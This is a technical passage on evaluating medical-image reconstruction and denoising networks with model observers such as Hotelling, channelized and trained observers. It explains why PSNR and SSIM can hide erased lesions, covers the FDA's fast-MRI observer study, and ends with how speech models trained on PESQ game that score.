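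Wiegmann and Ford (2026), in *Resolution–noise characteristics of common FDK filter kernels*, state their score in full. They compared 16 filter settings for a small-animal CT scanner by the diameter of the smallest disc for which a non-prewhitening observer reaches a d′ of 3, at contrasts of 500 and 100 HU. The four best settings at 500 HU tied at 0.90 mm, but at 100 HU they ranged from 3.56 to 3.86 mm. The uncertainties were about 0.17 mm, so this difference is not very secure, but testing only at 500 HU would have missed it.

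Developers can also exploit a test signal known in advance. If the test lesion is always a round spot with a radius of four pixels, they can train a network to sharpen spots of that size and shape, or to add one wherever the noise slightly resembles one. A weak observer would then do better on the test, but lesions of other shapes might fade and false spots might appear in images of healthy patients. Testing images with no lesion can reveal such false spots. Sereda and Jha looked for lesion-like patterns in lesion-free images and found a d′ of 0.022 to 0.033 after denoising, compared with 0.028 before, so their networks showed no clear sign of inventing lesions of the kind tested.

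An evaluator can therefore fix the signal without telling developers what it is, or draw it at random from a range fixed in advance. Sometimes, though, the signal has to be known. *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (2026) uses d′ as an objective for choosing scanner settings. Nobody knows a patient's lesion before the scan, so the formula uses a hypothetical sphere 4.2 mm across with a contrast of 43.8 HU, the average in the study's lesion library. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but once the search has maximised d′ for this sphere, an independent test of the settings needs other lesions or another observer.

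### Why processing cannot help an ideal observer

No image processing can raise an ideal observer's performance above what it achieves on the raw data. Processing the raw measurements and then having an observer look for lesions in the resulting images is itself a method of detecting lesions from the raw measurements. The ideal observer is by definition the best such method, so no combination of processing and observer can outperform it.

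The argument doesn't depend on how the processing works, so it covers neural networks as well as simple filters. Training on data from thousands of other patients doesn't let a network exceed the limit, because the ideal observer already knows the statistics of the whole population.

In the simulation by Sidky and colleagues, the limit is the 86.57% that the ideal observer achieves on the raw measurements. If a reconstruction appeared to exceed a limit like this, the evaluator should look for a mistake:

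- The estimate may be too high, because of a small test set or because the evaluator tuned and tested the observer on the same images. Chen, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography*, reused their images in this way because they had only 45 pairs for each lesion location, and they warn that their AUCs may be optimistic. Sidky and colleagues simulated 4,000 scans of each kind and kept half for testing.
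- The task may have changed. One observer may have had to search for the lesion, for example, while the other knew where it would be.
- The supposed limit may not have come from an ideal observer. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) describes an approximation to the ideal observer that substantially outperformed the Hotelling observer on a randomly lumpy background. A nonlinear network could therefore do some of the ideal observer's work and lift a Hotelling observer above its own raw-data score.
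- The processing may have had access to something besides the raw data, such as a full-dose scan of the same patient.

The limit applies only to the ideal observer, so weaker observers can gain from image processing. In the example with five noisy pixels, a filter that divides those pixels by three makes the noise even again. The non-prewhitening observer's d′ then rises from 1.24 to 1.81, while the Hotelling observer's stays at 1.81 because it already made this correction. Li and colleagues found that a small neural network observer also detected signals better after a three-layer network had denoised the images. *Patient Exposure Optimisation Through Task-Based Assessment* found that stronger settings of a commercial reconstruction algorithm increased the percentage of correct answers from a channelized Hotelling observer that reproduced human responses.

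People are weak observers in this sense. A radiologist can't find a tumour in raw X-ray measurements, so reconstructing an image helps enormously even though it adds no information. A doctor may therefore do no worse after processing that lowers the ideal observer's score, and a weak observer's score can rise even when the processing hasn't recovered any information.

### Grading a network on its own training loss

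Developers of denoising networks more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the output with a cleaner reference image:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE)

R is the range of possible pixel values, and MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the two images. For a given R, PSNR depends on the network only through the MSE, which many denoising networks are trained to minimise directly. Grading such a network by PSNR therefore means grading it on its own training loss, on a logarithmic scale with the sign reversed.

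In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) trained their networks to reduce squared error, then used the same measure to choose the number of layers and filters. They left PSNR out of their results because it would only have repeated the root-mean-square error (RMSE). As with the number plates, testing on new images can rule out memorisation, but it can't show whether reducing squared error was the right aim.

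Erasing a small lesion has almost no effect on PSNR. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels contains 262,144 pixels. If each has noise of variance σ², the total squared error is about 262,144σ², and completely erasing the 25-pixel lesion from the worked example would add only 4σ². If a network removed about 60% of the squared error, PSNR would rise by 4 dB. Erasing the lesion as well would reduce that gain by only about 0.0002 dB.

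Minimising squared error also tends to make faint lesions fainter. Sereda and Jha explain that the best possible output by this measure is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. If a faint spot has a one-in-ten chance of being a lesion, the output should show it at a tenth of the lesion's brightness. d′ stays the same if the noise shrinks by the same factor, so experiments are needed to show whether detectability falls.

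SSIM, the structural-similarity formula, compares an image's local brightness, contrast and pattern with those of a reference image. The training loss also uses a reference image, though the two measures aren't identical. In the denoising studies, SSIM usually rose along with PSNR.

### What happened to the lesions

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared denoising networks of different depths on simulated nuclear-medicine images with random lumps in the background. RMSE fell from 75.4 in the noisy images to 13.1 after a three-layer network and 11.5 after a 13-layer one, while SSIM rose from 0.37 to 0.94 and 0.95. Yet every main observer they tested did worse on the denoised images than on the noisy ones. For the Hotelling observer and an approximation to the ideal observer, the loss grew as the networks got deeper. These losses occurred even though half of the training images contained the test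 signal, which gave the networks an advantage.

To find where the information was lost, Li and colleagues traced it through a simpler, purely linear network. With 15 layers, the Hotelling observer's AUC stayed at 0.638 until the last layer, where it dropped to 0.616. That layer combines 32 filtered versions of the image into one, so some information is lost. In the nonlinear networks, detectability fell most for the smallest signals and did not fall significantly for the largest, as expected when the training loss weights every pixel equally.

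These images were highly simplified, and a real scan might contain more information for a network to use. Yu and colleagues therefore simulated heart scans of 4,800 virtual patients with realistic anatomy. The scans were SPECT scans, which map a radioactive tracer in the body, and used 5% to 20% of the normal dose. Denoising significantly improved RMSE and SSIM for all four kinds of heart defect at every dose, but did not significantly improve the AUC for any of them. The networks reduced the noise, but they also reduced the average difference between hearts with and without a defect, and the second effect outweighed the first. Denoising removed visible defects from some images and added false ones to some images of healthy hearts.

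Kc and Zeng (2024), in *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, tested eight denoising methods on CT images at a quarter of the normal dose. Six raised PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 dB, and SSIM rose as well. None substantially improved the detection of small, faint discs, and detection remained worse than at the normal dose. The PSNR figures came from one patient and the detection results from a simulated test object with a uniform background, so the difference in images may explain some of the disagreement.

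Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating both kinds of score on the same images. They studied photoacoustic imaging, in which pulses of laser light make tissue emit ultrasound. Their best network had a relative squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.327 for a conventional method. For lesions 10 mm deep, the networks also did well on AUC, but the highest AUC came from a conventional method that estimates the speed of sound in the tissue along with the image. For lesions 20 mm deep, where less light arrives and the contrast is lower, that method again had the highest AUC and the networks had the lowest, although their squared error had hardly changed. For very dense breasts, which were absent from the training data, the best network's AUC at one of the deep locations was 0.72, while all three conventional methods reached 0.90.

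PSNR can therefore rank methods in the opposite order to detectability, but it doesn't always. Sereda and Jha's denoising networks improved PSNR by about 4 dB and slightly improved the detection of their faintest lesions. Even in the full-dose scans, detectability was only about 2% higher than in the noisy ones, so the networks had little room to improve it. All of these results come from model observers detecting artificial lesions, mostly in known places. Yu and colleagues decline to conclude that neural-network denoising doesn't work, since a different training loss might preserve the defects.

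Fidelity scores are still useful, because an image chosen for detectability alone could preserve one small test spot and get the rest of the anatomy wrong. Sidky and colleagues found that choosing settings by RMSE favoured over-smoothed, patchy images, and they suggest minimising RMSE only among settings that keep detectability above a chosen level.

### When the formula stops being valid

A serious objection to fixed formulas is that new methods may break their assumptions. The frequency formula for the non-prewhitening observer requires noise with the same statistics throughout the region of interest, and software that treats every object the same way. Older CT reconstruction comes close to meeting these requirements, but iterative and neural-network reconstruction don't, because their smoothing can depend on what is in the image. For example, they may smooth a plain area more than the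 area around a lesion, so noise measured in the plain area would underestimate the noise around the lesion.

In *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain*, Poludniowski, Titternes and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by calculating AUC for a 2 mm iodine-filled feature both with the frequency (Fourier) formula and directly from the pixels of repeated scans (spatial).

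| Reconstruction | Fourier AUC | Spatial AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 0% strength | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| Iterative, 50% | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| Iterative, 100% | 0.853 | 0.827 |
| Neural network, low strength | 0.868 | 0.850 |
| Neural network, medium | 0.880 | 0.852 |
| Neural network, high | 0.893 | 0.855 |

Stronger iterative processing improves detection according to the Fourier formula but makes it slightly worse according to the direct calculation. For the neural network, the Fourier formula shows a gain of 0.025 from low to high strength, while the direct calculation shows only 0.005. A formula fixed for older scanners would thus have overstated how much newer software helps the observer.

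They also compared both calculations with five human readers on a second scanner. People do worse than the non-prewhitening observer, so the comparison used a version with internal noise, which stands for the variability of human perception and judgement:

AUC = Φ( d′ / √(2(1 + β)) )

With β = 3, the AUC in the worked example falls from 0.92 to 0.76. Poludniowski and colleagues chose this value to make the spatial calculation agree with the readers, so the good agreement on the overall level is not a test of the calculation. It is more informative that this single value worked in the spatial calculation for three lesion sizes and two strengths of processing, while the Fourier calculation with the same value overstated the benefit of stronger processing. A larger β would have brought the Fourier results closer to the readers, but the two calculations would have disagreed for unprocessed images,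 where they should match in theory. There were no reader results for those images to settle the question.

The objection is right about the Fourier formula, but it doesn't show that evaluators should give up fixed scores. They can revise a score when its assumptions fail, and fix the new version before the next comparison. Here they would adopt the spatial calculation, set β from the existing reader data, choose the lesions, and then score old and new software in the same way. The 2025 paper by Poludniowski and colleagues cites values of β from about 0.6 to 10. If every method gets the same β, changing it can't alter their order, but it can make the gap between their AUCs larger or smaller, so it is worth settling first. Evaluators could also replace the formula with a trained observer, as *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) does for MRI.

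The spatial calculation requires many repeated scans (110 for the results in the table) of a physical test object that contains the lesion. The Fourier formula is more convenient because it can give a d′ for any imaginary lesion from a single set of measurements, but a developer could then try a hundred lesions after the scan and report only the most favourable result.

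## Learned observers: trained with the method or after it

Networks trained on squared error tend to erase faint lesions, so several groups have added an observer to the training loss to preserve the information the observer uses. Others train an observer only after the reconstruction method is finished, and use it in place of the classical formulas. Evaluators report an AUC in both cases. When a network was trained with an observer in its loss, a high AUC from that observer shows mainly that the training worked. The network can't have adapted to an observer trained afterwards, but that observer has been fitted to the network's images, and people who read the images may not be able to adapt to them in the same way.

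### A fixed observer in the loss

Lantz, Sidky and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing signal detectability in learning-based CT reconstruction*, simulated breast CT scans with only 128 X-ray views. So few views leave streaks in the image, which a network can learn to remove along with the noise. The network trained on squared error alone had the lowest squared error of those tested. But a channelized Hotelling observer applied to that network's images detected a tiny, faint spot with an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing. An ideal observer of the raw measurements would have reached 0.86.

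They then added a term to the loss, which they called the signal promoter:

Loss = squared error + λ · SigPro

SigPro = − average of ŝᵀ( f(y + s) − f(y) )

Here y is a noisy image, f is the network, s is a small bright spot as it looks in the noisy image, and ŝ is the same spot as it should look in the output. For each training image, the computer runs the network with and without the spot and subtracts the second output from the first. It multiplies this difference by ŝ, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. The sum is large if the network preserves the spot and near zero if the network erases it. The minus sign turns a large sum into a low loss, and λ sets how much this term counts relative to squared error.

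The signal promoter is a simple model observer with a fixed template, ŝ. The sum in the formula is the difference between this observer's average responses with and without the spot. Dividing that difference by the spread of the responses would give d′. Lantz and colleagues left out this division because training was more stable without it. As a result, a network that doubled the contrast of both the spot and the noise would double the sum without changing d′. The squared-error term discourages this only indirectly, because it uses images without a planted spot. It penalises the network for brightening specks of noise that happen to look like the spot, but when λ is large, the gain from a larger sum can outweigh that penalty.

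The squared-error network was trained further at 20 values of λ between 0 and 0.20. The planted spots appeared at 1,000 random locations in one version and always at the same location in another. The test spot was half as bright as the training spots and appeared where none of them had been. The test therefore differed from the training task, although it used the same kind of spot.

As λ rose, the channelized Hotelling AUC tended to rise, and so did the squared error. The largest λ is best by this AUC alone, but the images at large λ had degraded, in the paper's words, "beyond any acceptable clinical standard". With random locations, high weights also seemed to add bright features that were not in the simulated breast. Training with a single location produced fewer of these features but generally a lower AUC, so an evaluator comparing the two versions by AUC would have favoured random locations,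 the version that appeared to add more false features.

Lantz and colleagues also raised the AUC with a much simpler method, mixing some of the original noisy image back into the output of the squared-error network. The more they added, the higher the AUC, until it levelled off at about 0.80. The signal promoter with random locations had a higher AUC than this at any given squared error, so it was doing more than letting noise through. Still, the comparison shows that a developer who maximises the Hotelling observer's AUC will tend to process the image as little as possible, because the observer copes well with noise but cannot recover what the processing discards.

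### Using a weaker observer to choose the weight

To choose a value of λ, Lantz and colleagues used an observer with a different template, the signal-Laplacian. This template has positive weights at the centre of the spot and negative weights in a ring around it, so the observer measures how much the spot stands out from its immediate surroundings. This makes the observer sensitive to fine-grained noise, so some smoothing improves its performance.

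A simple case shows why this observer has a preferred amount of smoothing. For a spot with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) profile in white noise, the signal-Laplacian observer has 71% of the Hotelling observer's d′. Blurring the image first with a Gaussian √2 times as wide as the spot raises this to 92%, and more blurring lowers it again. No amount of blurring improves the Hotelling observer's d′. In the breast images, the signal-Laplacian AUC likewise peaked at small weights, 0.005 for random spot locations and 0.007 for a single location, and then slowly fell.

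A peak in the observer's AUC lets a developer choose λ, but the peak might be at the wrong value. Lantz and colleagues offer the signal-Laplacian observer only as a possible stand-in for a human reader. All their images were simulated, and they ran no reader study. If a developer uses this observer to choose λ, its AUC at that λ is no longer an independent result, because the developer chose λ to maximise it.

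The same group went on to use such observers in training. *Investigation of different model observers for including signal-detectability* (Ongie, Lantz and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained with a loss that contains either the signal-Laplacian observer or a non-prewhitening observer with a filter that imitates the eye. The group hypothesised that these observers resemble people more than the Hotelling observer does, and found that training on them could preserve weak signals while changing the noise in a way that might help human readers. This may well be a better training loss, but an observer used in training can no longer serve as an independent check, so evaluating these networks requires a different one.

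A network can also be trained to match a good image rather than to make the signal as strong as possible. *A detection-task-specific deep-learning method* (2025) describes a network for heart scans taken from fewer angles than usual. Part of its loss is the squared difference between two sets of channel outputs, one from the network's image and one from a scan with all the angles. Channels of this kind have reproduced human performance on this task. This part of the loss is lowest when the two sets agree, so making a defect more conspicuous than it is in the full scan does not reduce it. A channelized Hotelling observer with the same channels would still be a poor independent test of the network, because the network was trained to match the channel outputs that this observer uses.

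### Training the observer together with the denoiser

A fixed template requires the developer to know what the signal looks like, but real tumours vary. Li, Li and Anastasio (2024), in *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising*, let the observer learn the signal during training. They took chest CT images, inserted realistic lung nodules into half of them, and simulated low-dose versions. Their hybrid loss was

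L = (1 − λ) · L_physical + λ · L_task

L_physical is the squared error of the denoised image. In one version, L_task is the error of a small neural network that acts as the observer. The network converts a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability that a nodule is present. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake produces a large error. In the other version, the observer learns to approximate the Hotelling observer.

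They first trained the denoiser on squared error alone. Then they attached the observer, froze all but the last few layers of the denoiser, and trained those layers and the observer together. They trained the last layers because Li and colleagues (2021) had found that a linear denoiser lost most of its information about the signal there.

When nodules could appear anywhere in the lung, denoisers with 9 to 15 layers had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.58 before the joint training and 0.70 to 0.71 after it. Deeper networks did slightly worse without the joint training, but depth made no significant difference after it. The joint training reduced fidelity only slightly unless the observer's term dominated the loss. With three trainable layers, the root-mean-square error rose from 1.34 to 1.36 at λ = 0.7, but to 2.11 at λ = 0.99. The images also looked blurrier as λ increased.

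In this experiment, the observer trained with the denoiser was also used to evaluate it. That is less circular than grading a language model with its own reward model, because the observer's answers were checked against whether a nodule was actually present, and the 20,000 test images were new. The AUC is therefore good evidence that this observer could find more nodules. But a denoiser and an observer that train together could develop a signal that other observers can't use. For example, the denoiser might detect a nodule and make the whole image slightly darker. The observer would learn to use the brightness, and the AUC would rise without any nodule becoming easier for a radiologist to see. Li, Li and Anastasio describe nothing of this kind, and retraining only the last layers makes such a signal harder to develop, but an AUC from the jointly trained observer could not rule it out.

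Joint training can't raise the AUC above the ideal observer's limit on the raw data. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) estimates this limit for simulated MRI by training a neural network to detect signals in the raw measurements. But a score below the limit doesn't show that the images suit people.

### Changing the task or the observer

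*Investigating the impact of data consistency in task-informed learned image reconstruction method* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "observer-shift" to mean testing with a different observer from the one used in training, and "task-shift" to mean testing on a different task. A method that has learned only to score well with one observer on one task should do badly when either changes.

Li, Li and Anastasio tested for observer-shift on nodules in a known position. Their observers were a newly trained copy of the small network, the Hotelling observer, a regularised Hotelling observer and a channelized one. The regularised observer discards the directions in which the images hardly vary, because dividing by such tiny variances makes the calculation unstable. The channelized observer was the most like a person because it had human-like channels and internal noise.

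All four judges tended to do better as λ increased, though by very different amounts, so the improvement was not confined to the observer in the loss. After training with the approximate Hotelling observer, the ordinary Hotelling judge did as well as the regularised one and the new small network. After training with the small network, it did much worse than those two unless λ was as high as 0.99. The human-like observer improved greatly when the loss used the approximate Hotelling observer and λ was large, but otherwise did not improve significantly. Most clinical images are meant for people, so the weak transfer to this observer is a more serious concern than the instability of the Hotelling calculation. Li, Li and Anastasio consider reader studies critical for any method of this kind.

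Task shift also reduced performance. A denoiser trained for nodules at one fixed position did much worse on nodules at random positions than a denoiser trained for random positions did. The denoiser trained for random positions lost much less when tested on the fixed position. The gap widened steadily as the nodule moved further from its training position, up to 20 pixels away. A new judge was trained for each new task, so the losses can't come from judges untrained on the new positions and must come from the images. Developers can partly protect themselves by training on the harder task. An evaluator should test on a wider range of signals than the developer used, because a test on the training task alone would miss the problem.

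Shao and colleagues limit what the network can change. Incomplete measurements determine only part of an image. A standard calculation recovers that part, and the network, trained with an observer in its loss, fills in only the rest. The network therefore can't contradict the measurements to improve the observer's score. It could still add a false lesion, but only if the lesion lay entirely in the part that the scanner did not measure.

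### The FDA's study of fast MRI

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, kept the observer out of the method's training. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a neural network can make up for a faster MRI scan. The paper gives their views, not FDA policy.

An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image, and it can save time by skipping some. One study simulated scans that were 4.9 times faster than normal, with about a fifth of the data, and 16.4 times faster, with about 6%. The conventional method combined the signals from eight receiver coils by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The AI method passed the resulting image through a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, trained to minimise squared error against the fully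 sampled image.

The task tested resolution. Each synthetic brain image had either a short line (a singlet) or two neighbouring points (a doublet) inserted into its white matter, both slightly blurred, and the observer had to say which it was. Points that are close together merge into what looks like a line, so the shortest doublet that an observer can recognise indicates how much fine detail the image retains. Unlike a detection task, this one can expose a network that keeps a bright mark in the right place but gets its shape wrong.

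The observer was a neural network with eight convolutional layers. Yu, Zeng and colleagues trained it on 168,000 fully sampled images, then trained a separate copy further for each combination of speed and reconstruction method, using images from that combination. They used different brains to train the U-Net, train the observers, test them and run the reader study.

They also tried to keep the observers from becoming better than people. One trained reader, who was not a physician, looked at sets of 50 pairs of conventional images and picked the doublet in each pair. Each set had its own signal length, brightness and scan speed. The observer's training for each speed included only the kinds of signal that the reader got right every time. The paper calls this "human-label alignment", but the labels were the true ones, since the reader had made no mistakes on these signals. The procedure left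 out signals that the reader found difficult, so that the observer would have less chance to learn cues that people miss.

### How well the observer matched its readers

The FDA team then compared the observers with four other readers, also trained non-physicians. The team had decided beforehand to count an observer as similar to the readers if its proportion of correct choices was within 0.1 of theirs, including the statistical uncertainty. Each reader judged 160 pairs of images under all four combinations of speed and method. The signals were 5 to 8 mm long.

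| Images | Readers correct | Observer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 4.9× | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, 4.9× | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Conventional, 16.4× | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, 16.4× | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Every comparison passed, although in two of them the confidence interval reached 0.095. Passing means that the observers were roughly as accurate as people, but not that they measured the difference between the two methods correctly. At 16.4×, the U-Net raised the readers' accuracy by 0.07 but the observer's by only 0.01. For the shorter signals (5 and 6 mm), the readers went from 0.83 to 0.93 and the observer from 0.91 to 0.94. On these figures, the U-Net did help people at the higher speed, but the observer's accuracy reflected little of that benefit because the observer already read the conventional images better than people did.

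The margin of 0.1 was too wide to detect this. Yu, Zeng and colleagues chose it partly because AUCs in an earlier mammography study had ranged from 0.631 to 0.905 between readers. They describe it as relatively relaxed and say their aim was to follow trends in human performance, not to establish that reconstruction methods are equivalent. But variation between readers is a poor guide to how much error an observer can have before it misjudges a comparison. A more useful margin would apply to the gain from one method over another and be smaller than the gain the evaluator hopes to detect.

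### What the faster scans lost

The U-Net's images scored much higher than the conventional images on the standard fidelity scores. At 4.9×, PSNR rose from 28.4 to 33.9 dB and SSIM from 0.68 to 0.82. At 16.4×, PSNR rose from 26.6 to 33.5 dB and SSIM from 0.59 to 0.81. PSNR is calculated from squared error, which the U-Net had been trained to minimise against the same kind of reference image, so the PSNR gain was largely an improvement in its own training objective.

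By the trained observer's AUC, the U-Net images were still much worse than fully sampled images for the smallest signals. At 4.9×, the AUC was about 25% lower than with full sampling for 4 mm signals and 5% lower for 5 mm signals. At 16.4×, it was about 40% and 10% lower, even though the test signals at that speed were almost twice as bright. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the AUC for 4 mm signals was at most about 0.75 at 4.9× and 0.60 at 16.4×. In one 16.4× image, the U-Net turned a line into what looked like two points. The conventional image did not have this error, but its PSNR and SSIM were lower.

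The loss came from skipping measurements, not from applying the U-Net. At 4.9×, the U-Net did significantly better than the conventional method on 4 and 5 mm signals, so it recovered some of what the fast scan lost. At 16.4×, the observer's scores for the U-Net were level with or slightly below those for the conventional method at most signal lengths. The comparison with full sampling is still the right one for a hospital deciding whether to replace slow scans with fast ones, and neither PSNR nor SSIM would have shown the loss on 4 mm signals.

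The 25% figure is less certain than the validation might suggest, because the readers never saw 4 mm signals. The alignment procedure may also have contributed to the drop. Every kind of signal that the reader could identify in the faster scans was also identifiable at full sampling, and probably some shorter or fainter ones were too. The observer for full scans may therefore have been trained on signals that the other observers were given only in full scans, before their further training. A direct check would be to train all the observers on the same signals and have people read the 4 mm pairs.

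### What to fix before training a judge

An evaluator who uses a Hotelling formula can fix everything except the averages and covariances, which come from each method's images. A trained observer leaves more open. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, suggest a way to fix the judge without fixing its weights. They choose a family of observers, V, such as all the decision rules that a particular neural network could learn, and measure how much the best member of the family can learn from the images:

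I_V = H(Y) − min over v in V of E[ −log v(Y | X) ]

X is the image and Y is the true answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, which is 1 bit if a signal is present half the time. The last term is the average penalty for the probabilities that the best observer in V gives to the right answers. If H(Y) is 1 bit and this penalty is 0.4 bits, the images contain 0.6 bits of information that observers in V can use. Processing the images can raise this amount when V is limited, but not when V contains every possible observer, because the measure then already reflects the best possible use of the image.

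This definition uses the same family of observers for every method, though the best weights may differ. The score also remains useful when AUC is close to 1, because it still rises as an observer becomes justifiably more confident. However, training only approximates the theoretical minimum. If it works better on one method's images than on another's, the comparison will partly reflect that difference in training.

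Every judge therefore needs the same stopping rule, even if that means different amounts of training. For example, each judge could train until its accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving. A fixed number of training steps might leave one judge undertrained. An evaluator who could extend the training whenever a favoured method scored badly could raise that method's score without changing any images.

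The family of observers must also be chosen with care. In *Model-based deep CNN-regularized reconstruction for digital breast tomosynthesis*, Gao, Fessler and Chan (2023) trained observers to find clusters of tiny calcium deposits, an early sign of breast cancer, in images from several reconstruction methods. Very deep networks could not rank the methods because they reached an AUC of 1 whatever the images. Gao, Fessler and Chan therefore used three smaller network designs of similar size, trained each several times from different random starting points, and combined the resulting rankings. They liken variation between designs to variation between human readers, and variation between training runs to one reader's inconsistency.

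Combining several training runs makes the result less dependent on one lucky run. Limiting a judge's capacity can change which method wins, so the evaluator should set the limit using older images, before scoring the new methods. The evaluator should also choose the number of training runs and the rule for combining them at that stage. Otherwise a developer could train twenty judges and report only the most favourable one.

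The judge must be trained on images that are in neither the method's training set nor the test set. A reconstruction network may do unusually well on patients from its own training set. A judge trained on those reconstructions would then have learned from cleaner images than those in the test, and might score the method too low.

If a task leaves out an important failure, changing the observer cannot make up for it. In *Task Performance or Artifact Reduction?* (2021), Roca, Herman and colleagues trained U-Nets for fast MRI with different settings and asked four people which of two image patches had a small spot at its centre. The observers scored highest with a setting that also produced bright spots elsewhere in some images. These false spots seldom affected their choice, because they knew where to look. Even with human observers, the task did not penalise artefacts that the researchers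 considered unacceptable. A task in which the signal could appear anywhere would be more likely to penalise them.

### Frozen or retrained weights

An evaluator can either train one observer and freeze its weights, or retrain it for each method. Suppose a method shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Nobody could recognise a lesion in the result, but a Hotelling observer recalculated from the shuffled images would have the same d′, because the shuffle moves the signal and the noise together and can be undone. With its original weights, the observer would apply them to the wrong pixels and score close to chance. That low score would match what people can see, while the unchanged d′ would show that the information was still there.

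Real processing is milder, and a frozen observer can then be the misleading one. Suppose a new scanner produced the noise from the earlier example, three times as strong in five of the 25 pixels. A Hotelling observer's d′ would fall from 2 to 1.24 if it kept the weights calculated for even noise, but only to 1.81 if the weights were recalculated. About three-quarters of the frozen observer's loss would therefore come from its outdated weights rather than from the scanner.

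How well a frozen observer works on new images depends on how similar they are to its training images. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes observers that learn from human judgements of image similarity. After training on one collection of images, some of them did almost as well on a second collection with similar low-level distortions as observers trained on that collection. On a third, less similar collection, all of them were several percentage points worse. Differences between reconstruction methods are often no larger than that, so a frozen observer could easily rank two methods in the wrong order if one of them produced images unlike those in its training set.

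Retraining removes this handicap but may overcorrect. The FDA readers gained more from the U-Net at 16.4× than the retrained observer did, because the observer had learned to cope with conventional images that still gave people trouble. Herman, Roca and colleagues likewise concluded that, for detecting a small signal, an ideal observer would probably choose a different MRI scan speed than people would. But radiologists also get used to new kinds of image, so a completely frozen judge may underestimate them. How much they can adapt has to be measured in experiments with readers, because it can't be inferred from a judge's training data.

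It therefore makes sense to use both a frozen and a retrained judge. If both score a new method lower than the old one, the method has probably lost information about the signal. If only the frozen judge does, the information may have survived in a form that people have to learn to read or can't read at all, and those are the images to show to readers first. A method can also raise the frozen judge's score while lowering the retrained one's. Smoothing can do this when it helps a weak observer but discards detail. The evaluator then has to decide whether the images are for people or for another program, which could learn to use the detail that smoothing removes.

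## Quality metrics used as training losses for speech and images

CT researchers put an observer into the training loss so that networks would stop erasing lesions. Similarly, speech researchers have long trained models on PESQ, a formula that predicts how good a recording will sound, and in 2026 image researchers trained at full scale on FID, the usual score for image generators. Both scores improved as intended, but when people compared the outputs, they generally preferred speech models trained without PESQ and image generators trained with FID-like distances.

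### What PESQ computes

Speech enhancement means removing noise from recorded speech. Researchers can ask listeners to rate how good the result sounds from 1 to 5, then average the ratings into a mean opinion score. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts this average by comparing the processed recording with a clean recording of the same speech. It matches the two in loudness and timing, converts both into a representation that imitates hearing, adds up the differences over time and frequency, and maps the total onto the five-point scale.

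The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standardised PESQ in 2001 for telephone networks. Aalto University's *Objective estimators for perceptual quality* lists the kinds of damage PESQ can judge reliably, such as transmission errors and lost packets. The list omits distortions caused by spectral processing, such as "musical noise", which noise removal tends to produce. The ITU withdrew PESQ in 2018 in favour of its successor, POLQA, but researchers kept using PESQ. *Navigating PESQ* (2025) reports that a Google Scholar search for 2024 returned over 4,600 results for PESQ and little more than 100 for POLQA.

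PESQ is therefore a fixed score, but developers can still train on it.

### Two ways to train on PESQ

Training requires a gradient, which shows how to adjust the network to improve the score. Some steps of PESQ don't provide one, so developers use a substitute.

One substitute is a differentiable copy of the formula, most commonly torch-pesq, which skips the time alignment and simplifies the loudness matching. Its developers reported that training on the copy alone gives poor results and suggested adding a second loss, SI-SDR, the ratio in decibels of the power of the clean speech in the output to the power of everything else. The output's volume does not affect this ratio.

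The other substitute is a second network, D, that learns to predict PESQ. It receives the clean spectrogram X and the enhanced one X̂. The two networks train together on these losses:

Loss for D = average of (D(X, X) − 1)² + average of (D(X, X̂) − Q)²

Loss for the enhancer = average of (D(X, X̂) − 1)²

Q is the true PESQ score of the enhanced speech, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first loss trains D to output 1 for a perfect match and Q otherwise. The second trains the enhancer to produce speech for which D outputs 1. The enhancer's loss usually contains other terms as well.

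Either way, the enhancer optimises an imitation of PESQ, which is itself an estimate of what listeners would say.

### The PESQetarian

De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, tested the effect of optimising only PESQ. They trained the same network design once on squared error and once on a differentiable copy of PESQ. Training on squared error raised the PESQ of noisy recordings from 1.97 to 2.78. The network trained on PESQ, which they named the PESQetarian, reached 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art.

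The PESQetarian's output had an SI-SDR of −19.8 dB, so the distortion had roughly 95 times the power of the speech. The noisy recordings started at 8.4 dB, and a model trained with squared error raised them to 18.8 dB, though this comparison favours squared error because minimising it is closely related to maximising SI-SDR. POLQA fell from 3.11 to 1.46. A speech recogniser got 8.5% of words wrong, against 8.3% on the noisy recordings, so the words were still recognisable, but high-pitched artefacts accompanied them. Ten audio experts rated ten samples of each kind from 0 to 100 and put the PESQetarian last, below the unprocessed noisy recordings.

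A third network, trained to raise PESQ and lower SI-SDR at the same time, learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. De Oliveira and colleagues then changed only the first sample of each noisy recording to a large value and obtained a PESQ of 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

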